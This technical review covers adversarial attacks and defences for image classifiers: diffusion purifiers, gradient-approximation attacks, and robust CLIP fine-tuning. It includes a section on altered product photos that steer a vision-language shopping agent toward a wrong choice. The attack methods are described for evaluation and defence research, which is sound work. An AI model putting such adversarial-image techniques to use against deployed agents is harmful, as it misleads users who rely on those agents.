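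Unpredictable noise is a weaker defence when an attacker needs only one mistake and can submit the same image repeatedly. If the defence labels an attacked image correctly in 70% of noise draws, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is under 3%.

A majority vote over many purifications removes most of this luck. If a single run classifies an image correctly 70% of the time, a vote over 11 runs does so 92% of the time, but if a single run is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 25% of the time. Voting pushes each image towards being always right or always wrong. It also recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to noise. Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs at 200 forward steps raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same, using 40 times the compute.

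EOT estimates the gradient of the average prediction, so when a defence uses a single draw, EOT attacks a slightly different classifier from the one actually used. Liu and Wei describe it as a transfer attack for this reason. Voting over many runs also largely removes this mismatch. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) builds on this idea by treating a random purifier as a deterministic classifier defined by the average over infinitely many runs. It also computes full gradients, so that neither a poor gradient nor a lucky draw inflates the score.

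### A purifier that is hard to differentiate

Hoang and colleagues addressed the problem of randomness by making purification deterministic. Their purifier, PurSAMERE, searches near the input image for one that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well after noise is added, favouring images whose neighbours also reconstruct well. The search takes 232 steps and uses fixed noise, which the attacker is assumed to know. Unlike DiffPure's classifier, theirs is also trained on purified images.

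The search radius plays the same role in this purifier as the noise level does in others. Hoang and colleagues report 91.18% clean and 48.17% robust accuracy at a radius of 2, 88.45% and 63.35% at 2.5, and 85.68% and 69.08% at 3. The last robust accuracy would be far above that of any other purifier with known noise, and close to that of the adversarially trained networks of 2023.

However, their only white-box attack is BPDA, again with the stand-in that returns its input unchanged. They explain that the purifier is hard to differentiate because it clips pixel values and runs an iterative search. They do not attribute any of the robustness to blocked gradients, but their tests do not rule this out. With the same stand-in, GDMP's robust accuracy was 75.59%, and a better gradient lowered it to 24.06%. The corresponding drops for ADP and DiffPure were 33 and 35 points. For DISCO, a purifier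 that predicts each pixel's clean colour with a neural network, robust accuracy fell from 47.18% to zero.

More attack steps do not make up for a poor gradient. When Hoang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 20 to 200, on 1,000 images, robust accuracy barely changed, at 67.9%. Their comparison with other purifiers is also uneven. They list 69.08% for their own method and 16.8% for DiffPure as results under the same BPDA attack, but the 16.8% comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which describes exact gradients through the whole pipeline.

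Clipping hardly hinders an attacker, since its gradient is zero only for values outside the permitted range. The search is harder to differentiate through, because each of its steps already uses a gradient and so requires second derivatives. But an attacker could differentiate through a search shortened to a few steps, as Lee and Kim did for DiffPure. Until someone tries this, the 69.08% is a loose upper bound and is not directly comparable with figures from full-gradient attacks.

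Even simple operations can produce similarly doubtful robust accuracy. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) got 38.25% robust accuracy on ImageNet just by converting images altered by AutoAttack back to ordinary RGB, in which every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. They interpret this as a sign that attacked images are fragile, and base their defence on that fragility. But the attack had not accounted for rounding, and an attacker who knows about it can round during the attack and keep only changes that survive.

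An attacker can also avoid differentiating the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attacks on one DDIM-based purifier and tried them on others without access to the targets' gradients or outputs (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*). With a budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers that filter, compress or denoise the image. All the purifiers shared one classifier, which makes transfer easier, and PurSAMERE's specially trained classifier might resist better. The paper also lists DiffBreak, a 2025 attack on diffusion purifiers, but DiffBreak limits the change to an image by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of ℓ∞, so its success rates are not comparable with these figures.

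## Diffusion defences on ImageNet

Most published tests of purifiers on ImageNet put a diffusion model for 256×256 images in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Lee and Kim attacked such purifiers with 20 steps of PGD and 20 EOT draws per step. They compared the purifiers with three ResNet-50s adversarially trained by Wong, Engstrom, Salman and their colleagues, which were attacked with ordinary 20-step PGD. The table gives percentages.

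| Defence | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Wong | 53.83 | 28.04 |
| Adversarial training, Engstrom | 62.42 | 33.20 |
| Adversarial training, Salman | 63.86 | 39.11 |
| DiffPure | 71.48 | 38.71 |
| Lee and Kim's improved purifier | 70.74 | 42.15 |

DiffPure is about as robust as the best of the three trained networks, and its clean accuracy is 7.6 points higher. Lee and Kim's improved purifier is 3.0 points more robust than Salman's network, but that difference is within the sampling error for the usual 512 images.

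Nie and colleagues had reported 44.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and about 71% clean accuracy for DiffPure. They used a WideResNet-50-2, which has wider layers than a ResNet-50, so the stronger attack probably explains only part of the drop to 38.71%.

### Why large networks reverse the result

The best large adversarially trained networks perform far better than both purifiers. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L has 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the ViT-g/14 of Wang, Li and colleagues has 83.9% and 71.0%. DiffPure's robust accuracy is about 21 points lower than the Swin-L's and 32 points lower than the ViT-g/14's, and it is also less accurate than both on clean images.

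The ResNet-50 comparison uses the same classifier architecture for both defences, but DiffPure is much larger overall. Adversarial training has to fit all the robustness into the ResNet-50's 25 million or so parameters, whereas DiffPure leaves the ordinary weights unchanged and adds a diffusion model with roughly half a billion parameters. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s also used early training recipes. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, which is similar in size to a ResNet-50, is ten points more robust than DiffPure and uses no generative model.

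A larger classifier might not close the gap. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim replaced the WideResNet-28-10 behind each purifier with a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters. Robust accuracy rose from 46.84% to 51.13% for DiffPure but only from 55.82% to 56.88% for their improved purifier. For NADD, a newer purifier, it rose from 59.52% to 60.01%.

Putting a purifier in front of a robust network does not seem to help either. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested this on 11 of the best ImageNet models on RobustBench, using CRDR, a learned image compressor that discards fine detail and then generates plausible detail to replace it. All 11 models lost accuracy: 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images and 3.9 to 6.0 points under PGD at 4/255. Diffusion purifiers had the same effect on robust CIFAR-10 networks.

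### Short attacks

Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, where each step takes much more compute. Räber and colleagues tested the effect of the number of steps on CRDR, which takes little enough compute to attack on 5,000 images. At 4/255, its robust accuracy was 36.10% after 10 steps, 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Random defences such as diffusion purifiers usually need a longer attack than deterministic ones such as CRDR, so their ImageNet figures are probably several points too high.

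Measured robustness also depends on which gradients the attack uses. Räber and colleagues trained a small U-Net to imitate each compressor and used its gradients in place of the compressor's own (BPDA). Hyperprior kept 78.84% accuracy when they attacked it through its own gradients, but only 0.98% when they used the U-Net's. On CRDR, the attack was stronger with the compressor's own gradients.

They tried the same stand-in on Lee and Kim's improved purifier, and the attack failed completely. On 100 images with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without it. They suggest that the U-Net could not reproduce the variety of images the purifier produces from a single input. The experiment used about 2,000 hours of GPU time, but its failure is not evidence that the purifier is robust.

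### The 64-image re-test

Räber and colleagues next attacked the purifier using its exact gradient. They cut the defence to nine denoising steps, from 620 in each run of the original, so that the whole computation would fit in memory. They ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT at 8/255 on 64 images that the defence classified correctly, checking the label after every step.

Among images classified correctly at the start, accuracy averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100, with a low of 21.9%. Only nine of these images, or 14.1%, kept the right label at every check. To compare these figures with ordinary robust accuracies, Räber and colleagues multiplied the average by the defence's 70.7% clean accuracy, which gives 19.9%. The same adjustment turns 14.1% into about 10%.

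The paper describes 19.9% as only slightly better than CRDR, but its table lists CRDR at 8.86% for the same budget after 100 steps. The figure close to 20% is for a budget of 4/255.

The attack ran on two Nvidia A100 chips for two days and processed 16 images per chip per day. At that rate, testing the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses for ImageNet would take over 300 chip-days. With only 64 images, the 95% interval around 14.1% runs from about 8% to 25%.

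The re-test does not directly contradict the 42.15% in the table above, because it used twice the budget and a weaker defence. Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps make a purifier more robust on CIFAR-10. The re-test does show that an exact gradient can break a purifier that the stand-in gradient did not affect.

### Average and worst case over random draws

Let p_ik be the probability that a random defence labels image i correctly after attack step k. With N images and K independent checks, the expected average accuracy A and the expected share of images that are never misclassified S are

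$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_{ik}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\prod_k p_{ik}$$

Suppose one defence always classifies half the images correctly and the other half incorrectly, while another classifies every image correctly half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. After ten checks of each image, half the images have never been misclassified under the first defence, but only about one in a thousand under the second.

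S falls even without an attack. If a purifier mislabels an ordinary image once in 100 draws, the image has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 checks. The 14.1% therefore reflects both the attack and the purifier's own errors. Running the unattacked images through the same number of draws would separate the two. The 21.9% is also biased downwards, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is low partly by chance.

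Which figure to use depends on the attacker. Accuracy is close to S against someone who can resubmit an image until the defence fails, while the average accuracy on the final attacked image applies to someone who has one try and doesn't know the noise. The average is also the better figure to compare with the robust accuracy of a deterministic, adversarially trained network.

### NADD's claimed record

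*NADD* (2026) reports 76.23% clean and 44.23% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 at 4/255, and claims this is a record for both purification and adversarial training. The claim about adversarial training is wrong because the comparison includes only ResNet-50s, and the Swin-L's robust accuracy was already 15 points higher.

The method tries to use more noise without losing the content of the image. After each denoising step, it mixes the result with a target, which is the incoming image shifted by a small random amount:

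$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,x_{\text{denoised}} + w\,x_{\text{target}}$$

The developers wanted the output to end up in a ring around the incoming image, close enough to keep its class but far enough away not to recover the attack. Mixing has to stop before the last steps. When they continued it to the end in a CIFAR-10 test, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attack.

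By the paper's formula, the published ImageNet settings keep the weight w above about 95% until the mixing stops. The image that enters the last denoising steps would therefore be almost entirely the incoming one, with very little of the added noise left. If the settings are printed correctly, NADD on ImageNet resembles the purifier that Liu and Wei tested without initial noise, and its robustness comes mostly from the final denoising.

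The NADD evaluation used 512 images, 20 EOT draws and the full gradient, which is feasible to compute because NADD takes at most 38 denoising steps. But it is unclear which attack produced the 44.23% result on ImageNet. The NADD paper describes 20 steps of PGD with EOT for that dataset, yet labels the result as AutoAttack. Its table lists the result beside 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, both measured with PGD.

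If the AutoAttack label is correct, the comparison is biased towards NADD, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with EOT. A gap of that size on ImageNet would put NADD at about 33% under PGD with EOT, below DiffPure. If the label is a mistake, both defences faced the same attack, but NADD's two-point lead is well within the sampling error.

NADD's clean accuracy also needs an explanation. The most widely used ResNet-50 weights have about 76% clean accuracy without a purifier, and newer weights for the same network reach about 80%. Either NADD loses almost no clean accuracy or it used a better classifier than DiffPure did. NADD's developers leave attacks tailored to the mixing step for future work.

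### What purification costs at inference

NADD's developers timed the ImageNet purifiers on a single Nvidia H100:

| Defence | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's improved purifier, one run | 620 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |

Lee and Kim combine ten runs for each prediction, which at this speed would take almost eight minutes per image. Räber and colleagues timed the same purifier on an older RTX 3090, where 100 images took over an hour. The ResNet-50 alone classified the same images in half a second, so adding the defence made the process take more than 7,200 times as long. CRDR added 1.5 seconds, bringing the total to four times the classifier's own time.

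### Likelihood maximisation and diffusion classifiers

In 2023, Chen, Dong and colleagues proposed two other ways to use a diffusion model. Both rely on the fact that the model denoises an image better when the image resembles its training data. They add random noise z to an image x at many noise levels t and measure how badly the model predicts that noise. The average error gives a bound on the image's likelihood, meaning how probable the image is under the model:

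$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-z\rVert^2\big]+C$$

Here w_t weights the noise levels and C is a constant. Likelihood maximisation searches near the incoming image for the image with the lowest average error, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. The version that uses the EDM diffusion model is called LM-EDM. Its reported robust accuracy is 71.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but 18.7% on ImageNet at 4/255, less than half of DiffPure's.

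An exact attack on LM-EDM needs second derivatives, as does one on PurSAMERE's search. Robust accuracy measured with an attack that skips them could be much too high.

The second method needs no separate classifier. Its diffusion model takes a class label as an extra input, and the method measures the average denoising error e_y under each possible label y. The class probabilities are then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-e_y}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j}}$$

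If there are only three classes and the errors for an image are 40.2 under "cat", 41.5 under "dog" and 43.0 under "truck", the probabilities are about 75%, 20% and 5%. The robust diffusion classifier (RDC) first applies likelihood maximisation to the image and then scores the classes this way. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89.9% on clean images and 75.7% under attack. That is slightly more robust than the best adversarially trained ViT, at 74.97%, but 5.9 points less accurate on clean images. If the test used the usual 512 images, the difference in robust accuracy is well within the sampling error.

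The compute needed grows with the number of classes. With 100 noise levels per class, scoring a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,000 passes through the diffusion model, and scoring an ImageNet image takes 100,000. At DiffPure's speed on an H100, about 0.04 seconds per pass, one ImageNet image would take nearly 70 minutes. An attack with 100 gradient steps would take almost five days per image for the forward passes alone, or over six years for 512 images on one chip. Processing many passes in parallel would shorten this, but a thorough test would still take a lot of compute.

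Chen and colleagues designed a network that predicts the noise for all classes in a single pass, which removes most of the extra computation on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes at 256×256, each pass would output about 197 million numbers. A quick classifier could instead shortlist a few classes to score, but an attacker could fool it into leaving out the right one.

Nobody seems to have published a robust accuracy for RDC on the full ImageNet. None of the ImageNet comparisons by Lee and Kim, Räber and colleagues, or NADD's developers includes RDC.

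### Purifying web pages at full resolution

ImageNet classifiers take in small, fixed-size pictures, but many uses of vision models involve larger images in which one detail decides the answer. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages of 960×540 pixels, each showing five products with photographs from ImageNet. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes in images and text, had to pick the product a user asked for. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change, to make the agent choose it.

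The usual approach shrinks the input to the 256×256 pixels that the diffusion model accepts. This lowered the agent's accuracy by 16.5 points on clean pages. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, it lowered accuracy by 35.7 points because small letters became unreadable. Lin and colleagues instead purified overlapping 256×256 tiles at full resolution and blended them, which cut the losses to 3.0 and 4.0 points. A shop page takes about 15 tiles. With four denoising steps per tile, one purification took 1.05 seconds, while the original 200-step version of the purifier took 45.57 seconds. The low loss on TextVQA also depended on a vote over 20 purifications. Averaging the scores of four purifications lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

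The first attack on the agent did not account for the defence. The second, a same-page adaptive attack, optimised through the defence on the page it was tested on. The table gives percentage accuracy on 60 attacked pages. JPEG-60 is JPEG compression at quality 60, a baseline that takes little compute and uses no diffusion model. DC is a purifier that adds more noise to the regions the model attends to, and DC-4 is its four-step version.

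| Defence | Loss on clean pages (points) | Attacker unaware of defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise, no denoising | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4, more noise in the background | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG-60 drops below the 20% that an agent would get by guessing, because the attack steers the agent towards one particular wrong product. BPDA lets the attacker approximate gradients through JPEG's rounding, and because JPEG is deterministic, the attacker doesn't need to average those gradients over random samples.

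The diffusion purifiers lost between 8 and 34 points to the adaptive attack. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' remaining accuracy as an upper bound. The attack ran for only 60 steps and averaged over two random draws per step, compared with the 20 that Lee and Kim used. A longer attack with more draws could lower the diffusion figures considerably. The 80.8% figure most needs a stronger test, because it is 23 points above ordinary DC-4 after only a small change in background noise.

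## CLIP models fine-tuned on adversarial images

The defences described so far each protect a classifier for one dataset. CLIP can classify images from any dataset by comparing them with sentences, so one robust CLIP could in principle serve many datasets. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image network. It had 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on ImageNet, but 0.0% robust accuracy on both, even at a budget of 2/255.

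The usual remedy is to fine-tune the image encoder briefly on attacked images while keeping the text encoder fixed. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

### Two losses

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It pulls the embedding of each attacked image towards the sentence for the correct class and away from the sentences for the other classes:

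$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

Here z is the attacked image, φ the image network, ψ the text network, t_k the sentence for class k and y the correct class. The constant τ comes from CLIP's original training and magnifies small differences in similarity.

Suppose there are only two classes and τ is 0.01. A clean photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.28 to the cat sentence and 0.25 to the dog sentence, so the cat class has a probability of 95% and the loss is 0.05. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.25 and 0.27 lowers the probability to 12% and raises the loss to 2.13. Training is the usual min-max problem, with CLIP's similarities in place of a classifier's scores.

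FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor sentences. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image network, φ_Org, and trains the new one to give an attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

They also proved that keeping the embedding in place preserves CLIP's answers. For any sentence t,

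$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\ \le\ \frac{2}{\lVert\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2$$

If an image's embedding moves only slightly, its similarity to any sentence also changes only slightly, whether or not the sentence describes an ImageNet class.

### What fine-tuning gains and costs

The table gives the results of Schlarmann and colleagues for ViT-L/14, in percent. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets, which include CIFAR-10 but not ImageNet. Robust accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is measured at a budget of 4/255.

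| Model | Training budget | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 74.9 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 87.5 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 89.5 | 25.9 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 79.6 | 37.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
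| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 77.7 | 34.6 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Both fine-tuning methods trained on ImageNet images, so their ImageNet figures are not zero-shot. TeCoA also used the labels, which is why it can match or exceed plain CLIP on clean ImageNet images while losing accuracy almost everywhere else. Its robust accuracy of 44.3% is 15 points below Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and 27 points below Wang, Li and colleagues' ViT-g/14.

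The CIFAR-10 figures are zero-shot. Fine-tuning at 4/255 raised robust accuracy from zero to 37.1% for TeCoA and 34.6% for FARE, but lowered clean accuracy by 15.6 and 17.5 points. Those robust accuracies were measured at half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Even the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has higher clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy at the full budget is higher than theirs at half. Neither fine-tuned CLIP model is therefore competitive with a network trained for CIFAR-10.

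The attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used seem adequate. They ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss and on the targeted logits-ratio loss, for 100 steps each. The other two add very little on an adversarially trained network such as that of Mądry and colleagues. The sample size is a larger source of uncertainty. They attacked only 1,000 images per dataset, which gives an interval of about three points either way around a figure near 37%, so the CIFAR-10 results do not clearly separate TeCoA from FARE.

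FARE leads TeCoA by half a point in average robust accuracy over the 13 datasets at 4/255, but nearly all of this lead comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE has 50.0% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy there, about what guessing would give. It probably assigns nearly every image the same label, which an attack can hardly change. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE's advantage in clean accuracy and its 3.6-point robust lead at 2/255 do not depend on PCAM.

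### Why adapting to ImageNet damages other datasets

On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 makes and models, plain CLIP labels 77.9% of clean images correctly, and TeCoA at 4/255 only 37.9%. ImageNet has a few broad classes for cars, such as convertible and minivan. TeCoA trains the network to match every ImageNet photograph of a convertible to the same sentence, so its loss doesn't reward the network for distinguishing an Audi convertible from a BMW.

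Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, give a simple way to write this down. Let Δr be the change that fine-tuning and the attack make to an image's embedding, after scaling to length one, and let s_i and s_j be the scaled embeddings of two sentences. CLIP's preference for sentence i over sentence j changes by

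$$(s_i - s_j)^{\top}\,\Delta r$$

TeCoA's loss depends only on such differences between pairs of ImageNet sentences. The direction that separates "Audi" from "BMW" may matter little for any of those pairs, in which case the network can drift far along it without a penalty.

FARE penalises embedding drift in every direction equally. Its clean accuracy on Stanford Cars is 63.8%, which is 14 points below plain CLIP but 26 above TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues measured drift on 500 ImageNet validation images as the mean squared distance from the original CLIP embedding of the clean image. Without an attack, the distance was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE. Under an attack designed to increase it, the distance was 335.0 for TeCoA, 81.9 for FARE and 903.8 for plain CLIP. TeCoA's embeddings of clean images are therefore further from the originals than FARE's embeddings of attacked images.

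FARE drops the labels but still depends on ImageNet images. On EuroSAT's satellite photographs, which look very different from ImageNet's images, its clean accuracy is 18.3%, against 22.5% for TeCoA and 62.6% for plain CLIP. FARE also loses 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 3.3 on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes in larger pictures. It seems to preserve CLIP's embeddings mainly for images that resemble those it was fine-tuned on.

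The damage extends beyond classification. LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, uses CLIP's image network and depends on both the length and direction of the embedding. TeCoA's loss depends only on direction because it uses a cosine. Schlarmann and colleagues put the fine-tuned networks into LLaVA without retraining the rest. LLaVA's score for captioning clean photographs from the COCO dataset, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 115.5 to 88.3 with TeCoA and to 102.4 with FARE.

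### Why the budget must match

Papers on robust CLIP use budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and figures for different budgets are not comparable. Mao and colleagues trained at 1/255 and reported an average gain of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues retested that model alongside two of their own, also trained at 1/255, which have larger image networks than its ViT-B/32. The table gives percentages for these models, with zero-shot averages over the same 13 datasets as before.

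| Model | ImageNet clean | ImageNet 1/255 | ImageNet 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 1/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, Mao and colleagues | 54.6 | 35.8 | 3.4 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 9.8 |
| TeCoA, newer recipe | 70.3 | 53.2 | 8.0 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 9.6 |
| FARE | 62.1 | 32.9 | 0.2 | 60.5 | 38.0 | 2.9 |

At 4/255, this FARE model keeps only 2.9% robust accuracy, compared with 32.4% for the larger FARE model above. Its 38.0% was measured at a smaller budget, so a reader who sees a robust accuracy near 40% for a fine-tuned CLIP should check the test budget first.

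The two TeCoA rows also show that gains on ImageNet can transfer poorly to other datasets. The newer recipe, which uses a different optimiser and ten PGD steps instead of two, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 15.7 points and robust accuracy by 17.4 points. Over the other 13 datasets, clean accuracy rose by only 2.8 points and robust accuracy did not improve.

Training at a larger budget improves robustness at that budget but lowers clean accuracy more. Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA on ViT-B/32 separately at each budget and tested it at the same budget on 16 datasets, including ImageNet. From 1/255 to 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 56.3% to 37.5% and robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 14.0%. At 2/255, using the larger ViT-L/14 instead of ViT-B/32 raised their TeCoA's clean accuracy from 49.2% to 64.1% and its robust accuracy from 26.3% to 40.0%.

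### Combining the two losses

Most work since FARE has tried to combine TeCoA's use of text with FARE's closeness to the original model. PMG-AFT adds a penalty when the class probabilities drift from those of the original CLIP. AGFT drops the hard labels and trains towards softened versions of the original model's probabilities. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda et al., 2025) introduces QT-AFT, which uses a generative model's detailed description of each training image together with a FARE-like penalty.

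Cui and colleagues, who also developed AGFT, retrained all of these on ImageNet and compared them with their new method, TRAG. The table gives their results in percent for ViT-B/32, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 in both training and testing.

| Method | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
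| CLIP | 65.6 | 0.4 | 87.6 | 0.1 | 61.9 | 0.3 |
| TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 | 73.5 | 42.3 | 55.7 | 23.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1 | 32.0 | 80.1 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 32.1 |
| FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 | 78.4 | 49.1 | 56.9 | 23.8 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1 | 29.9 | 82.5 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 24.4 |
| AGFT | 56.4 | 33.6 | 83.1 | 53.6 | 59.9 | 32.8 |
| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 | 86.0 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 41.5 |

The captions made little difference in this test. QT-AFT was half a point more robust than FARE on average and one point less accurate on clean images. With ViT-L/14 the two were almost identical, at about 69% clean and 45% robust accuracy.

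TRAG adds a penalty to TeCoA's loss that is heavier for some directions of drift than for others. To choose the directions, Cui and colleagues compute how the text network's output for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names would move if its input changed slightly. Directions in which the output would move a lot get a heavier penalty because they are likely to separate related meanings, including meanings that no ImageNet class name expresses. Each name gives its own set of weights. For each image, the method averages these sets, giving most influence to the names most similar to the image according to the original CLIP. Raising the penalty's strength, λ, increases clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, the opposite of raising β in TRADES.

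TRAG's special weights account for only a small part of its gain over FARE. With a uniform penalty and everything else unchanged, the model still reached 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy. The special weights added 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy. The uniform version is close to FARE plus TeCoA's label loss, and it is five points more robust than FARE alone. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore seems to come from combining a label loss with a penalty on drift, and from the training settings.

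The average also makes TRAG look slightly better because it includes ImageNet, where its label loss helps most. Over the other 15 datasets, its clean accuracy is 58.8%, compared with 57.1% for FARE and 65.9% for plain CLIP. TRAG is still the best of the fine-tuned models on these figures, but the attacks used 20 steps, compared with 100 for Schlarmann and colleagues, and no independent group seems to have repeated the test. At 4/255, with ViT-B/32 trained for that budget, TRAG has 54.6% clean and 22.2% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets.

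All of these methods change only the image network. That is enough for zero-shot classification, where the defender writes the class descriptions, but when CLIP matches photographs with captions, an attacker may alter the captions instead. Cui and colleagues tested a TRAG version of CLIP on the Flickr30k dataset, averaging the rates at which a correct caption ranked first and in the top ten. The model scored 89.2% on ordinary captions and 54.2% after an attack that replaced words in the captions and left the photographs unchanged.

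*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that an image attacked against one simple sentence may no longer fool CLIP when it is compared with richer descriptions, so training on such images gives less robustness than it could. The paper's method instead attacks the average similarity to several machine-written descriptions. The paper claims substantial gains in zero-shot robustness over 16 datasets.

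### Fine-tuning on captioned web images

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced AdvFLYP in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. The method fine-tunes CLIP on one million captioned web images instead of ImageNet, training it to match each attacked image with its own caption, as in the original training. It also penalises drift in the embeddings and in the matching probabilities. In their tests, the embedding penalty mainly improved clean accuracy and the probability penalty mainly improved robustness. They trained a ViT-B/32 at 1/255 with two PGD steps and tested it on 14 datasets, none of them ImageNet.

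At 1/255, AdvFLYP averaged 55.8% clean accuracy and 37.7% under the full AutoAttack, compared with 51.4% and 32.2% for TeCoA. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 75.8% and its accuracy under attack was 50.2%. Its average accuracy under attack fell to 20.4% at 2/255 and to about 4% at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget. The web images seem to matter more than the caption-matching loss, because Xing and colleagues found no advantage over earlier methods when they applied that loss to ImageNet alone.

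The AdvFLYP paper's comparison with FARE looks unfair to FARE. It uses a retrained copy of FARE with 59.5% clean and 21.0% robust accuracy at 1/255. For the same network size and budget, Schlarmann and colleagues had reported 60.5% and 38.0%, and Cui and colleagues got 61.9% and 38.7%. The datasets differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a 17-point gap in robust accuracy. Against those higher figures, AdvFLYP is no more robust than FARE and less accurate on clean images. FARE was also slightly ahead when Cui and colleagues trained both methods on the same captioned images and tested them at 2/255 with a ViT-B/16. It had 59.4% clean and 30.1% robust accuracy, against 57.0% and 29.0%.

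The same papers report conflicting results for TGA-ZSR, which trains CLIP to keep its attention on the image regions that match the class name. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% robust accuracy at 1/255 under ten steps of PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues measured 29.3% at 2/255 with two of AutoAttack's attacks. TGA-ZSR's robustness is unproven, because the conflict could come from a fault in one of the evaluations or from differences between the networks, which each group retrained.

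### R-Adapt and a weak attack

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the DiffPure group) claim far better results than any of these. Their method, R-Adapt, keeps all of CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs the image slightly to remove fine detail, then mixes the output of the first attention layer with an array of numbers that is the same for every image. They train this array on 2,000 ImageNet images attacked at 4/255. They report 67.0% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy at 4/255, averaged over 16 datasets including ImageNet.

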